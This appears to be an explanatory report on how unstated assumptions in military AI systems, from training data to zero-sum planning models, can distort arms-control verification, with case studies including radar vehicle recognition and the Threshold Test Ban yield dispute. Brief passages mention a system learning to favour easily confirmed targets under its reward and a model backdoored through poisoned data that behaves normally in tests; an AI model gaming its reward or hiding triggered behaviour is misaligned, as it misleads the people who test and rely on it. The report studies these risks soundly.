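# How embedded assumptions in military AI systems affect the reliability of technical arms-control verification

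## Military AI, arms-control verification and embedded assumptions

Under arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, field or use. Verification is how each party checks whether the others are complying. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now relevant to both. Armed forces use it to sort satellite images and other sensor data, advise commanders and guide weapons, and diplomats have begun to discuss limits on some of those uses.

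Military AI systems depend on assumptions about the world that do not appear in their output. A program that labels a shape in a photograph as a missile launcher relies on an assumption about what missile launchers look like, but the analyst receives the label without being told the assumption. If the assumption is false, the analyst may wrongly conclude that a rival state has cheated on an arms-control agreement, or that it has not.

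### How states verify an agreement

What must be verified depends on the kind of agreement. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), distinguish treaties that keep a technology from spreading, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from bans, such as the ban on anti-personnel mines, and from caps, such as New START, which limited how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could keep. Other agreements govern only how armed forces may use a weapon in war. Verifying a cap requires counting weapons, while verifying a ban requires evidence that something does not exist, which is harder to get. To verify compliance with a rule about conduct in war, inspectors need to know what happened in a particular attack.

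Evidence of compliance comes from several sources. In a declaration, a state lists its weapons or facilities and their locations, and data exchanges keep the list up to date. Inspectors may visit a site and compare it with the declaration. States can also monitor each other without a visit, using their own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Few agreements use all of these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provide for inspections. Under the Cold War's SALT and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, as Lamberth and Scharre note, each side relied on its own intelligence collection, and the bans on mines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections, though they oblige states to be open about eliminating their stocks. States limit access because, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and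 Jane Vaynman have explained, the openness that reassures a rival about compliance can also show the rival where to strike.

Monitoring and verification are easily confused. Monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about what another state is doing, while verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping the agreement. If a satellite photographs six launch vehicles some distance from the base where their owner declared them, finding and counting the vehicles is monitoring. Whether they amount to a violation depends on the wording of the treaty, whether the owner gave notice of an exercise, what innocent explanations there are and how much six vehicles matter. Two governments can therefore accept the same photograph and disagree about compliance. If software labels the objects "undeclared launcher" rather than "vehicle", the label already includes part of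 the compliance judgement, and the official who signs the compliance finding may not notice.

Verification relied on assumptions long before anyone used AI for it. The parties to several Cold War treaties were mainly worried about nuclear warheads, but the treaties restricted whole classes of missile because outsiders could observe a missile far more easily than its payload. The missile was a proxy, something measurable that stood in for what the parties wanted to know. The negotiators all knew about this proxy and the treaty text set it out, but software can introduce proxies into the analysis without the parties discussing them.

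### The main kinds of military AI

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one kind of military system often do not apply to another, and that people who debate "AI" should say which system they mean. The systems that matter most for arms control are those that interpret sensor data, advise commanders or apply force.

Warning and image-analysis systems turn sensor data into labels and alerts, for example by identifying an object as a tank or a heat source as a missile launch. Newer systems use machine learning. Developers supply many examples labeled with the correct answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's parameters (its internal numbers) until its answers match. Wood and colleagues describe models that analyze photographs, video, radar, thermal and seismic signals, and platforms that combine them. One such platform, MetaConstellation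 from the American company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' tracking signals and social-media posts. Palantir says it also notifies users automatically when the data satisfy a rule they have set. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

Decision-support systems give commanders analyses, predictions or recommended actions but do not themselves use force. They date from the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees written by hand. Newer systems may combine several streams of intelligence into one picture, rank possible courses of action, or predict how an adversary will respond to each.

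According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), autonomous weapons are commonly characterised as weapons that, once activated, "can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention". States disagree on this wording. India, Japan and Singapore want all three functions in the definition, and caution that without "identify" it might include guided missiles. Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Not every autonomous weapon contains AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, and a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator.

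### What an embedded assumption is

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned Arthur Holland Michel's report on decision-support systems, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024). His account of assumptions begins with the fact that a computer can measure an object's size, speed or position, but not what those measurements mean. The number of calls between two mobile phones can be recorded, but to conclude that the owners belong to the same organisation, one must assume that so many calls indicate such a tie and that nobody else uses the phones. Intent is even harder to establish, because no instrument detects it and a system can only infer it from proxies. An embedded assumption is therefore a premise about the world that a system's output depends on but does not show.

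In his summary of the report for Just Security, Holland Michel gives the example of a military display programmed to treat any object travelling faster than 300 knots towards the user as a potential incoming threat and mark it with a red cursor. Commercial airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military installations, so in airspace they share, the display will mark harmless aircraft as potential threats. The rule might work well enough over an ocean with no civil traffic.

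In this example, the radar has measured speed and heading correctly, and the program has followed its rule. Holland Michel says that AI systems do not fail at all unless someone hacks them or they suffer a strictly technical malfunction, and that the fault lies with the humans who act on the output. This is chiefly a point about legal responsibility, and many engineers would call a display full of red airliners a failure. But it also matters for testing, because a test that looks only for malfunctions will pass the system.

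The same aircraft example shows how an assumption differs from uncertainty and bias, the two things people most often confuse with it. Uncertainty is doubt about whether an output is accurate or complete. For example, the radar may be unable to tell 295 knots from 305. The assumption is that a fast, approaching aircraft is hostile. Bias, in Holland Michel's usage, arises when people use a system in conditions that differ systematically from those they designed or trained it for, so that it performs worse on some kinds of case than on others. In this example, the system performs worse on airliners. A better radar would reduce the uncertainty but not change the assumption, so the airliners would still turn red. The categories overlap, though, because an assumption can produce a bias, and an assumption the user does not know about is another source of uncertainty.

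A system can attach high confidence to a conclusion whose premise does not hold where the system is used, because a confidence score reflects how closely a case matches patterns in earlier cases. Knowing what information a system lacks may not prevent mistakes. Crews shot down civilian airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020 with air-defence weapons whose target-recognition systems took in no data from air traffic control. Holland Michel infers that the operators probably knew this but were still apparently certain that the aircraft were hostile when they fired.

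People can at least read the 300-knot rule, which is harder to do with assumptions that a system learns from data. Holland Michel illustrates the difference with two missile-warning tools. The older kind identifies missiles by a short list of criteria, such as size, altitude, speed and trajectory, and a reviewer can dispute each one. A machine-learning tool may instead compare an object statistically with thousands or millions of labelled missiles in its training data. If most of the objects labelled as threats in that data were fast, the tool will probably label fast objects as threats, even though nobody wrote that rule. Holland Michel counts each of the model's millions of parameters as an assumption. That seems too broad, because a single parameter seldom corresponds to anything a person could state or deny. The assumption worth finding is the pattern that the parameters produce together.

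Human analysts make assumptions too, and Holland Michel agrees that no military intelligence analysis could do without them. A written rule has an advantage over a hunch because others can inspect it. But assumptions become more of a problem as software takes over more steps. In its comments on the report, the ICRC describes a hypothetical system that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, and a more ambitious one that predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. The second system's output depends on further premises about whose vehicle it is, what it is about to do and what would count as a good response. With the simpler system, an officer would have had to supply those premises, and a colleague could have asked about them. The same recognition and planning tools can also be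 used in autonomous weapons, where nobody reviews the individual output before the weapon fires.

### Where AI meets arms control

Holland Michel wrote about decisions to use force, not treaties, but his account also applies to verification because both involve inferring what measurements mean. AI and arms control overlap in three areas, and a false assumption causes different harm in each.

AI can help monitor compliance with arms-control treaties. Satellites and other sensors collect more data than human analysts can work through, so armed forces want software to do the first sorting. Wood and colleagues describe this for military intelligence in general, but detecting vehicles and structures and noticing changes on the ground are much the same tasks when the purpose is to check a treaty. When AI is used this way, a false assumption corrupts the evidence. A model trained on photographs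 of uncovered launchers might miss one under netting, or mistake a civilian lorry of the right length for a launcher, and the people who judge compliance would receive either error as an observation.

Militaries can also use AI in the forces that crisis safeguards are meant to restrain. These safeguards include hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and rules that keep warships apart, and many work by giving a commander an innocent explanation and time to consider it. The ICRC warns that faster decisions matter at the strategic level, where users' responses to machine-generated analyses may avoid or escalate a conflict. If one state announces a missile test but the other state's warning software cannot take announcements into account, the software will issue the same alert as it would for an unannounced test, even though both states have observed the safeguard.

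A treaty may also limit AI itself, for example by banning some kinds of autonomous weapon or restricting AI's role in the command of nuclear forces. Inspectors would then have to establish facts about software, which is hard because, as Lamberth and Scharre observe, a "smart" weapon can look like a "dumb" one of the same kind. Embedded assumptions would add a further difficulty. A promise that a weapon will never attack civilian vehicles is only as reliable as the assumptions the weapon uses to identify them.

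### The position in late 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for extensive on-site inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though the Kremlin pledged to respect the caps. Russia also halted the data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), but both sides continued to say they observed the limits. President Trump has since said that the treaty was being "grossly violated". Without inspections or data exchanges, each government had to check the other's claims mainly with its own satellites and other intelligence.

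New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor had begun by December. When the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Evidence about the two largest arsenals therefore comes chiefly from national technical means and other intelligence, which people or programs must interpret. If one of those programs contains a false assumption, there are no longer treaty declarations or inspection reports to expose the error.

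No agreement in force appears to both limit the military use of AI and provide a way to verify the limit, and proposals for such verification concern treaties that no state has yet signed. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, and treaties that count missiles do so regardless of the software they carry, but neither gives inspectors a standard for assessing a weapon's software. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it will be binding.

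## How assumptions enter a military AI system

Different people put assumptions into a military AI system at different times, from the official who writes the requirement to the engineer who installs an update years later. Suppose a defence ministry orders software to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, the long vehicles that carry a missile, raise it upright and fire it. Armed forces rarely publish the design history of such a system, but university researchers have described a similar one, and a military developer would face most of the same choices. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air-defence missile sites.

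### Choosing what to look for

A ministry wants to know how many missiles its rival could fire at short notice. Satellite images show only shapes on the ground, so someone has to choose a visible proxy. Cannaday and colleagues chose launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles, and their program used detections of these to identify missile sites. One of its thresholds was three apparent launch vehicles within 150 metres. That suits an air-defence battery, which parks its launchers close together. A long-range missile crew trying to survive an attack would more likely park its launcher alone under trees, and a detector with the same threshold would miss it.

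Intelligence staff will usually choose the proxy when they write the requirement. The document is preserved, but it may not present the choice as an assumption. For example, a requirement to "detect launchers at known bases" does not state the underlying belief that the rival keeps its launchers at bases the ministry knows about.

### Labels and training images

Analysts then mark the launchers in old images. If a long vehicle is under a tarpaulin, they have to decide whether to mark it as a launcher. The label file normally records their decision as a single word, with no indication of how certain they were.

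The detector also needs examples of places without launchers. For each known missile site, Cannaday and colleagues took images from 5 kilometres to the north, south, east and west, where the landscape is similar, so the program could not succeed merely by telling farmland from desert. But a spot picked by distance will seldom contain the lorry parks and building sites that most resemble a launcher base. When the researchers gave their launch-vehicle detector harder counter-examples, including empty launch pads and missiles, the share of launch vehicles it found fell from 99.7 to 97.5 per cent.

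All 101 sites in the training set were in China. The researchers kept them separate from the 16 sites in the search area, so the test was fair for China, but it did not show how well the program would work elsewhere. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out that adversaries conceal their most valuable equipment, and that some are better than others at avoiding collection. A ministry's archive of launcher images therefore includes only launchers that somebody managed to photograph, and it lacks the best-hidden crews. The team that assembles the data can record where each image came from, but it has no way to list the launchers that were never observed.

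Training can also produce assumptions that nobody on the team held. Shaya shows this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) with MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, on which a modern network identifies the vehicle correctly 99 per cent of the time. When Shaya blacked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network, it was still right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The network was recognising the ground, which it could do because MSTAR's training and test images share the same surroundings. Researchers had warned about this as early as 2004. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the link between background and vehicle type to the texture of the ground and the ratio between the vehicle's radar echo and the ground's.

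A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, shows 40 kinds of civilian vehicle in five scenes. With the vehicles blacked out, the network still scored 63 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy on complete images fell from 97 to 23 per cent when the scenes were missing from the training data. It rose to 31 per cent when Shaya showed only the vehicle, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

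Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and its percentages do not transfer to any particular military detector, but the mechanism might. If launchers in the ministry's images nearly always stand on concrete inside a fence, a detector trained on those images could miss a launcher in a forest and count a fuel lorry inside a fence as a launcher.

### The Air Force experiment of 2021

The best-known military example of a failed training assumption dates from December 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well with data from one sensor, which searched at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for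 several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure, reported in the headline as a success rate, was the program's confidence in its answers. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions. The program's output relied on the assumption that missiles in use would look like those in training, seen from the side and one at a time. Simpson blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. He did not give the number of trials, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, his account does not show which change caused the failure.

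Shaya isolated the effect of viewing angle by training networks on radar images taken at some angles and testing them at others, using the same amount of training data each time. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and to 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. In another test, Shaya left a few vehicle types out of the training images at the test angle. When the nearest images of those types were 45 degrees away, the network identified them correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. It mostly misidentified them as types it had seen at that angle. In arms control, where the vehicle of interest may be new, such a network might therefore report a new launcher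 as a familiar lorry.

Public results for military systems are sparser and less exact. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, the US military's main targeting and intelligence platform, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe older versions. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI software drew up plans of attack. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes an official who said that the software's mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the official's example, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon under cloud, which made sense only if the sky was clear.

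### Coded and learned assumptions

Cannaday and colleagues' program contains both kinds of assumption. The researchers set it to merge detections of a component that lie within 32 metres of each other, because that is about half the usual distance between launch pads at Chinese sites. Anyone who reads the rule can look up the spacing in another country and object. The network that recognises launch vehicles instead stores whatever it has learned about their shape, shadow or surroundings across millions of parameters. Finding out whether it depends on the concrete around a launcher requires experimenting on it, as Shaya did by blacking out the vehicle.

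Engineers also repair the two differently. They can change 32 metres to 50 in a moment and predict most of the consequences. To stop a network from relying on the background, they have to retrain it on different images, which may change its behaviour on cases it used to get right.

Holland Michel notes in his ICRC report that the rule-based decision-support systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain once developers had added too many rules. A reviewer can read any one of a thousand rules and still be unable to work out what they do together. He also contrasts rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input, with machine learning, which may not. This difference matters less for image detectors, because a trained network with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time, though that answer can be wrong.

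### Deciding which errors matter

Before training starts, someone must choose the number that the procedure will try to improve, and before use someone must choose how sure the detector has to be before it reports a launcher. Both choices put a price on errors. Cannaday and colleagues set their thresholds to maximise a common measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects correctly found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The score weights false alarms and misses equally. If there are 100 launchers, a detector that misses 10 and raises 30 false alarms scores 0.82, and so does one that misses 30 and raises one false alarm. The two get the same score even though the first would suit a government that fears a hidden force and the second a government that fears making a false accusation.

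This procedure produced the threshold of three launch vehicles. The threshold was sensible for the researchers, who wanted to shorten the list that an analyst has to check, and their final method cut errors by more than 85 per cent without losing any of the 16 known sites. In treaty monitoring, however, how to weigh a missed violation against a false charge is a political question. An engineer may settle it by using the customary formula, which will remain in the code with no note that the choice was political. How much a given error rate matters also depends on the base rate.

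Rewards can also teach a system a preference that its developers did not intend and may not notice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest in *AI Decision Support Systems* that a system might learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. If developers reward a launcher detector for confirmed finds, it could similarly learn to favour vehicles parked in the open. Researchers have observed this type of failure in experiments with advanced AI models, but their memo gives no case from a fielded military system.

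### The simulated adversary

Real images of another country's launchers are scarce, so developers make artificial ones. They may also simulate the rival's behaviour to plan where the detector should search. Probasco and colleagues point out that simulated data helps only if it represents reality accurately. Engineers can test a simulation of a missile's flight against actual flights. They have no comparable test for a simulation of what a government will do in a crisis, and Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of combat that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. If the simulated crews always return to base after an exercise, the detector will search mostly near bases. The contractor who wrote the simulation made that choice, and it is recorded in the simulation's code but not in the detector trained on the results.

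Planning software depends even more on an imagined adversary, because it ranks each option partly by how the rival would respond. Holland Michel warns that some programs may be built on the assumption that "what is bad for you is good for your opponent, and vice-versa". Game theorists call this a zero-sum contest, because the two sides' gains and losses add up to zero. If an outcome is worth U to one side, the program values it at −U for the other, so its developers need not find out what the other side wants. The assumption is tolerable when an interceptor faces an incoming missile. An invented example, in which higher numbers are better, shows why it fails for arms control.

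| Outcome | Value to state A | True value to state B | Value to state B in the zero-sum model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limits | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Only A exceeds them | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Only B exceeds them | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both exceed them | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the limits and 1 if both race. In the zero-sum model, however, state B gets −3 if both keep the limits and −1 if both race, so it prefers the race. The two columns for state B otherwise rank the outcomes in the same order, so the model reverses only the preference that gives B a reason to sign a treaty.

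Whatever numbers it uses, a zero-sum model cannot represent an agreement that benefits both sides, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. The true values already include a temptation to cheat, since B would get 4 if it alone exceeded the limits, and this is why states want verification. The zero-sum model also removes the reasons to comply. Software built on it would tend to treat a rival's offer of limits as a trick, and its users might then view ambiguous evidence with the same suspicion.

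It is hard to establish how common the assumption is in military software. Holland Michel's source for it is a 2008 paper on simulating adversaries in cyber warfare, and there seems to be no public evidence that any state's nuclear planning software contains it. Analysts can build models in which both sides lose, but they then have to estimate the rival's values separately, which introduces further assumptions.

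### Starting from a commercial model

The ministry could save time by adapting a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that someone else has already trained. It would then inherit whatever the model learned from images the ministry did not choose. Earlier projects borrowed in similar ways. *Deep Learning Meets SAR* (2020) reports that most early radar detectors used methods developed for ordinary photographs with minor changes, and Cannaday and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday pictures.

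Starting with a model trained on radar images may not reduce reliance on the background. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the network trained on photographs, so it relied more on the background. The two scored about the same on complete images from familiar conditions, so a buyer could not have detected the difference from the ordinary test score. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned a great deal about terrain during its first training, when it filled in hidden parts of radar images, but did not test that explanation.

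When the ministry uses a commercial language model, it inherits more assumptions and can see less of how they were made. The company chose the training text and decided what counts as a good answer, probably before it had any military customer in mind. It may keep detailed records of these choices but might give the ministry only the model and a short description. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that someone who corrupts the training data could make a model behave normally in tests but differently when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

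The range of possible uses creates another difficulty. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which one chatbot identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to vehicles. They accept the use of language models for decision support in principle, but want developers to limit each system to a defined set of tasks and test it on those. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) goes further, arguing that foundation models must meet the same established risk thresholds as other defence systems. On their account, the AI industry uses competition with China to justify faster adoption under weaker standards, which could leave American forces less secure.

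Only some of the AI that armed forces use is on the public record. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote Admiral Brad Cooper's public statement in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. They also describe how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in 2003. The claim that Maven contains Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, comes from the press. Air Force Times states it as fact and adds that the model ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways write only that Claude is "reportedly" integrated. None of these accounts describes a language model judging compliance with an arms-control treaty.

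### When states share the same errors

If two states build on the same model or data, their systems may make the same errors. Suppose two allies each have a detector that misses one launcher in ten. If the misses are independent, both detectors will miss the same launcher one time in a hundred, and an ally's agreement is valuable confirmation. If both miss launchers for the same reason, such as netting, they could miss the same launcher as often as one time in ten, and the second detector would add almost nothing. Two rivals' systems might both misclassify the same kind of civilian lorry as a launcher, and each government would then accuse the other on evidence that looked independent.

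Shaya's results make this plausible. The two networks differed in design and early training but learned the vehicles from the same images. Both relied on the background and did badly on new scenes, scoring 23 and 17 per cent. Shaya did not report whether they failed on the same pictures, and the argument depends on that. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper described in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), language models make their users' thinking more alike. This concerns individuals, so it supports a claim about governments only indirectly.

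Large military powers have secret image archives and can train their own models, which should make their errors differ. This is probably true to some extent of the United States, Russia and China, although there appears to be no public comparison of their systems. MSTAR, ImageNet and SARATR-X are open to everyone, and smaller states without their own archives have more reason to depend on such material.

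### Display and updates

Before an analyst uses the detector, an interface designer decides how much of this information to show. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of reporting a forecast. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, while the second states that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of cases with certain indicators. The second lets the user consider whether the indicators mean the same thing this time. A launcher display could likewise show which past images the new one resembles and where they came from. If it shows only "launcher, 90 per cent", the stored report may contain nothing more. Poor displays have contributed to disasters even without machine learning. Holland Michel notes the example of the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

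Assumptions can also become false after delivery, when a rival repaints its vehicles or a base closes. Air Force Times describes a case of outdated data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American cruise missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. Sources told CNN that the coordinates came from intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared, and former officials blamed people rather than AI. Software that uses such a database relies on its entries still being true, as a human planner does.

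Updates can bring new assumptions into a system. Developers send out revised models, and some armed forces want users to retrain systems in the field. Holland Michel warns that automatic updates may introduce unintended biases. The unit that installs an update may have no say in what it contains. If the approval documents name the product but not the version, nobody can later establish which assumptions were in the copy that labelled a particular image.

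## How assumptions distort AI-assisted treaty monitoring

A government makes a series of judgements before it finds a treaty violation, and a false assumption at any step can change the result. Seismic monitoring of underground nuclear tests is a good example because officials and scientists have publicly argued over every step. An analyst has to pick out a signal from the noise of wind, waves and traffic, decide whether an earthquake or an explosion caused it, and estimate the explosion's yield (the energy it released). Officials then compare the yield with the treaty limit and decide whether any excess counts as a violation.

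According to a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, analysts could classify over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes simply because they were too deep for an explosion or in an implausible place for one. The rule about depth reflects how far people can drill, but the rule about place depends partly on an assumption about where the Soviet government might test. If a program applied both rules and passed on only the remaining events, the analyst who received them would have no reason to think about that assumption.

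In satellite monitoring, one program may label the launchers at a base, count them and compare the count with the permitted number, so the official sees only the comparison.

### When to raise an alarm

Monitoring evidence is rarely conclusive, so someone must decide how strong it has to be before the agency raises an alarm. Statisticians measure its strength by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the evidence if a site is in violation divided by the probability of getting it if the site is compliant. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the agency should raise an alarm when

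likelihood ratio > [cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate)] ÷ [cost of a missed violation × base rate]

The rule follows from ordinary probability. Before any evidence, the odds that a site is in violation are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence gives the new odds. An alarm is worth raising if the new odds, multiplied by the harm of a missed violation, exceed the harm of a false alarm. Rearranging that condition gives the formula.

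Engineers can estimate the likelihood ratio by testing the detector, but someone has to assume the base rate and the harm from each type of error, because testing can't measure them.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites. A flag is then 47.5 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one. The table shows what happens if an agency runs the detector over 100,000 sites and raises an alarm at every flag.

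| Share of sites in violation | Violating sites flagged | Compliant sites flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The detector performs equally well in all three rows. At the lowest base rate, there are so many compliant sites that the 2 per cent falsely flagged far outnumber the real violations. If the agency considers both kinds of error equally bad, the rule requires a likelihood ratio above 9 when 10 per cent of sites violate, and the detector's ratio of 47.5 is well above that. When 0.1 per cent violate, the rule requires a ratio above 999, so the agency should ignore a lone flag unless it thinks a missed violation is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. Two governments could therefore receive the same flag from the same detector and disagree about whether to act on it, without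 either having miscalculated.

### Where the base rate and the costs come from

Nobody knows the true base rate of treaty violations, because states seldom admit to them and the record contains only those that someone discovered. An agency can estimate a rate from that record or from general suspicion of the rival. Software may also contain a base rate that no one chose deliberately.

Developers often train a detector on roughly equal numbers of violations and non-violations, because it would learn little from a set with one violation in a thousand. Suppose the detector then reports a 95 per cent probability of violation, or odds of 19 to 1, and that this is correct for the training mixture. If only 0.1 per cent of real sites are in violation, the same evidence supports a probability of about 1.9 per cent. Engineers can correct the odds with one multiplication if they know the violation rates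 in the training data and in the rival's territory, but they have to guess the second.

Past alarms can make the estimate of the base rate worse. At a true base rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector in the table flags 2,093 of the 100,000 sites. If analysts cannot check these flags but record them all as violations, next year's estimate of the base rate will be 2.1 per cent, 21 times the true rate. Without any new evidence about its rival, the agency would then expect about half of all flags to be correct, although only 4.5 per cent would be.

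How much doubt to accept in verification is a political judgement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number came from a seismologist, and each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

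Standards can also change with the available equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that in 1974 US officials considered yield estimates adequate if they were accurate to about a factor of two, meaning that the true yield very probably lay between half and twice the estimate. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3. Many people suspected that it had picked this figure because it was the claimed accuracy of an on-site measuring system it favoured.

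Assumptions about evasion had an even larger effect. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. According to the agency's report, someone who made cautious assumptions about monitoring and generous ones about the evader's engineering could conclude that a test of 10 or 20 kilotons might escape identification. Under the opposite assumptions, a test of a fraction of a kiloton would be identified. Most experts thought a good network of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, together with strict treaty rules, could monitor a limit of around 5 kilotons. A developer who trained a detector on simulated evasions would have to choose among these assumptions, and users would probably learn only the detector's reported success rate.

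### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty dispute

The best-documented case of an assumption distorting treaty monitoring did not involve AI. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for many years, but both governments said they would respect the limit. For much of that time, some Americans accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, based largely on a formula calibrated on rock unlike that at the Soviet test site.

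Seismologists usually estimated yield from P waves, pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth. They express the size of these waves as a magnitude, written mb, on a logarithmic scale where one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. To convert magnitude into yield they needed explosions of known yield, and they had few from the Soviet Union. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula for large explosions at the US test site in Nevada:

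log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × mb − 4.95

By this formula, a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.70. An equal explosion at the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, produces a larger magnitude. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath the Soviet site transmits P waves strongly. Seismologists called the difference in magnitude the bias, and most estimates put it between 0.35 and 0.45. Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45 for Kazakhstan.

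In 1977 the US government accepted that a correction was needed but, according to Evernden and Marsh, chose one of only 0.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of a few tenths has a large effect. The table applies the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons.

| True bias | Magnitude of the test | Estimated yield, no correction | Estimated yield, correction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
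| 0.35 | 6.05 | 411 kilotons | 231 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 6.15 | 548 kilotons | 308 kilotons |

Without a correction, the formula overstates the yield by a factor of 2.7 or 3.7. Even with the official correction, the test appears to be 1.5 or 2 times the legal limit. These figures are reconstructed because the government kept its constants secret.

A separate formula for the Soviet site provides a check. Seismologists later combined explosions of announced yield from several countries, adjusted them to the geology of part of the Kazakhstan site and obtained

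mb = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The second formula gives a 150-kiloton test a magnitude of 6.20. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to about 630 kilotons, which is 4.2 times too large. The two formulas may not be strictly comparable, because different people calculated the magnitudes behind them, but a factor of three is a reasonable round figure for the uncorrected error and may be too low. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached magnitude 6.2, about what the second formula predicts for a test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons.

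The accusation had political consequences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as established fact. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Senate had not approved the treaty, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet tests.

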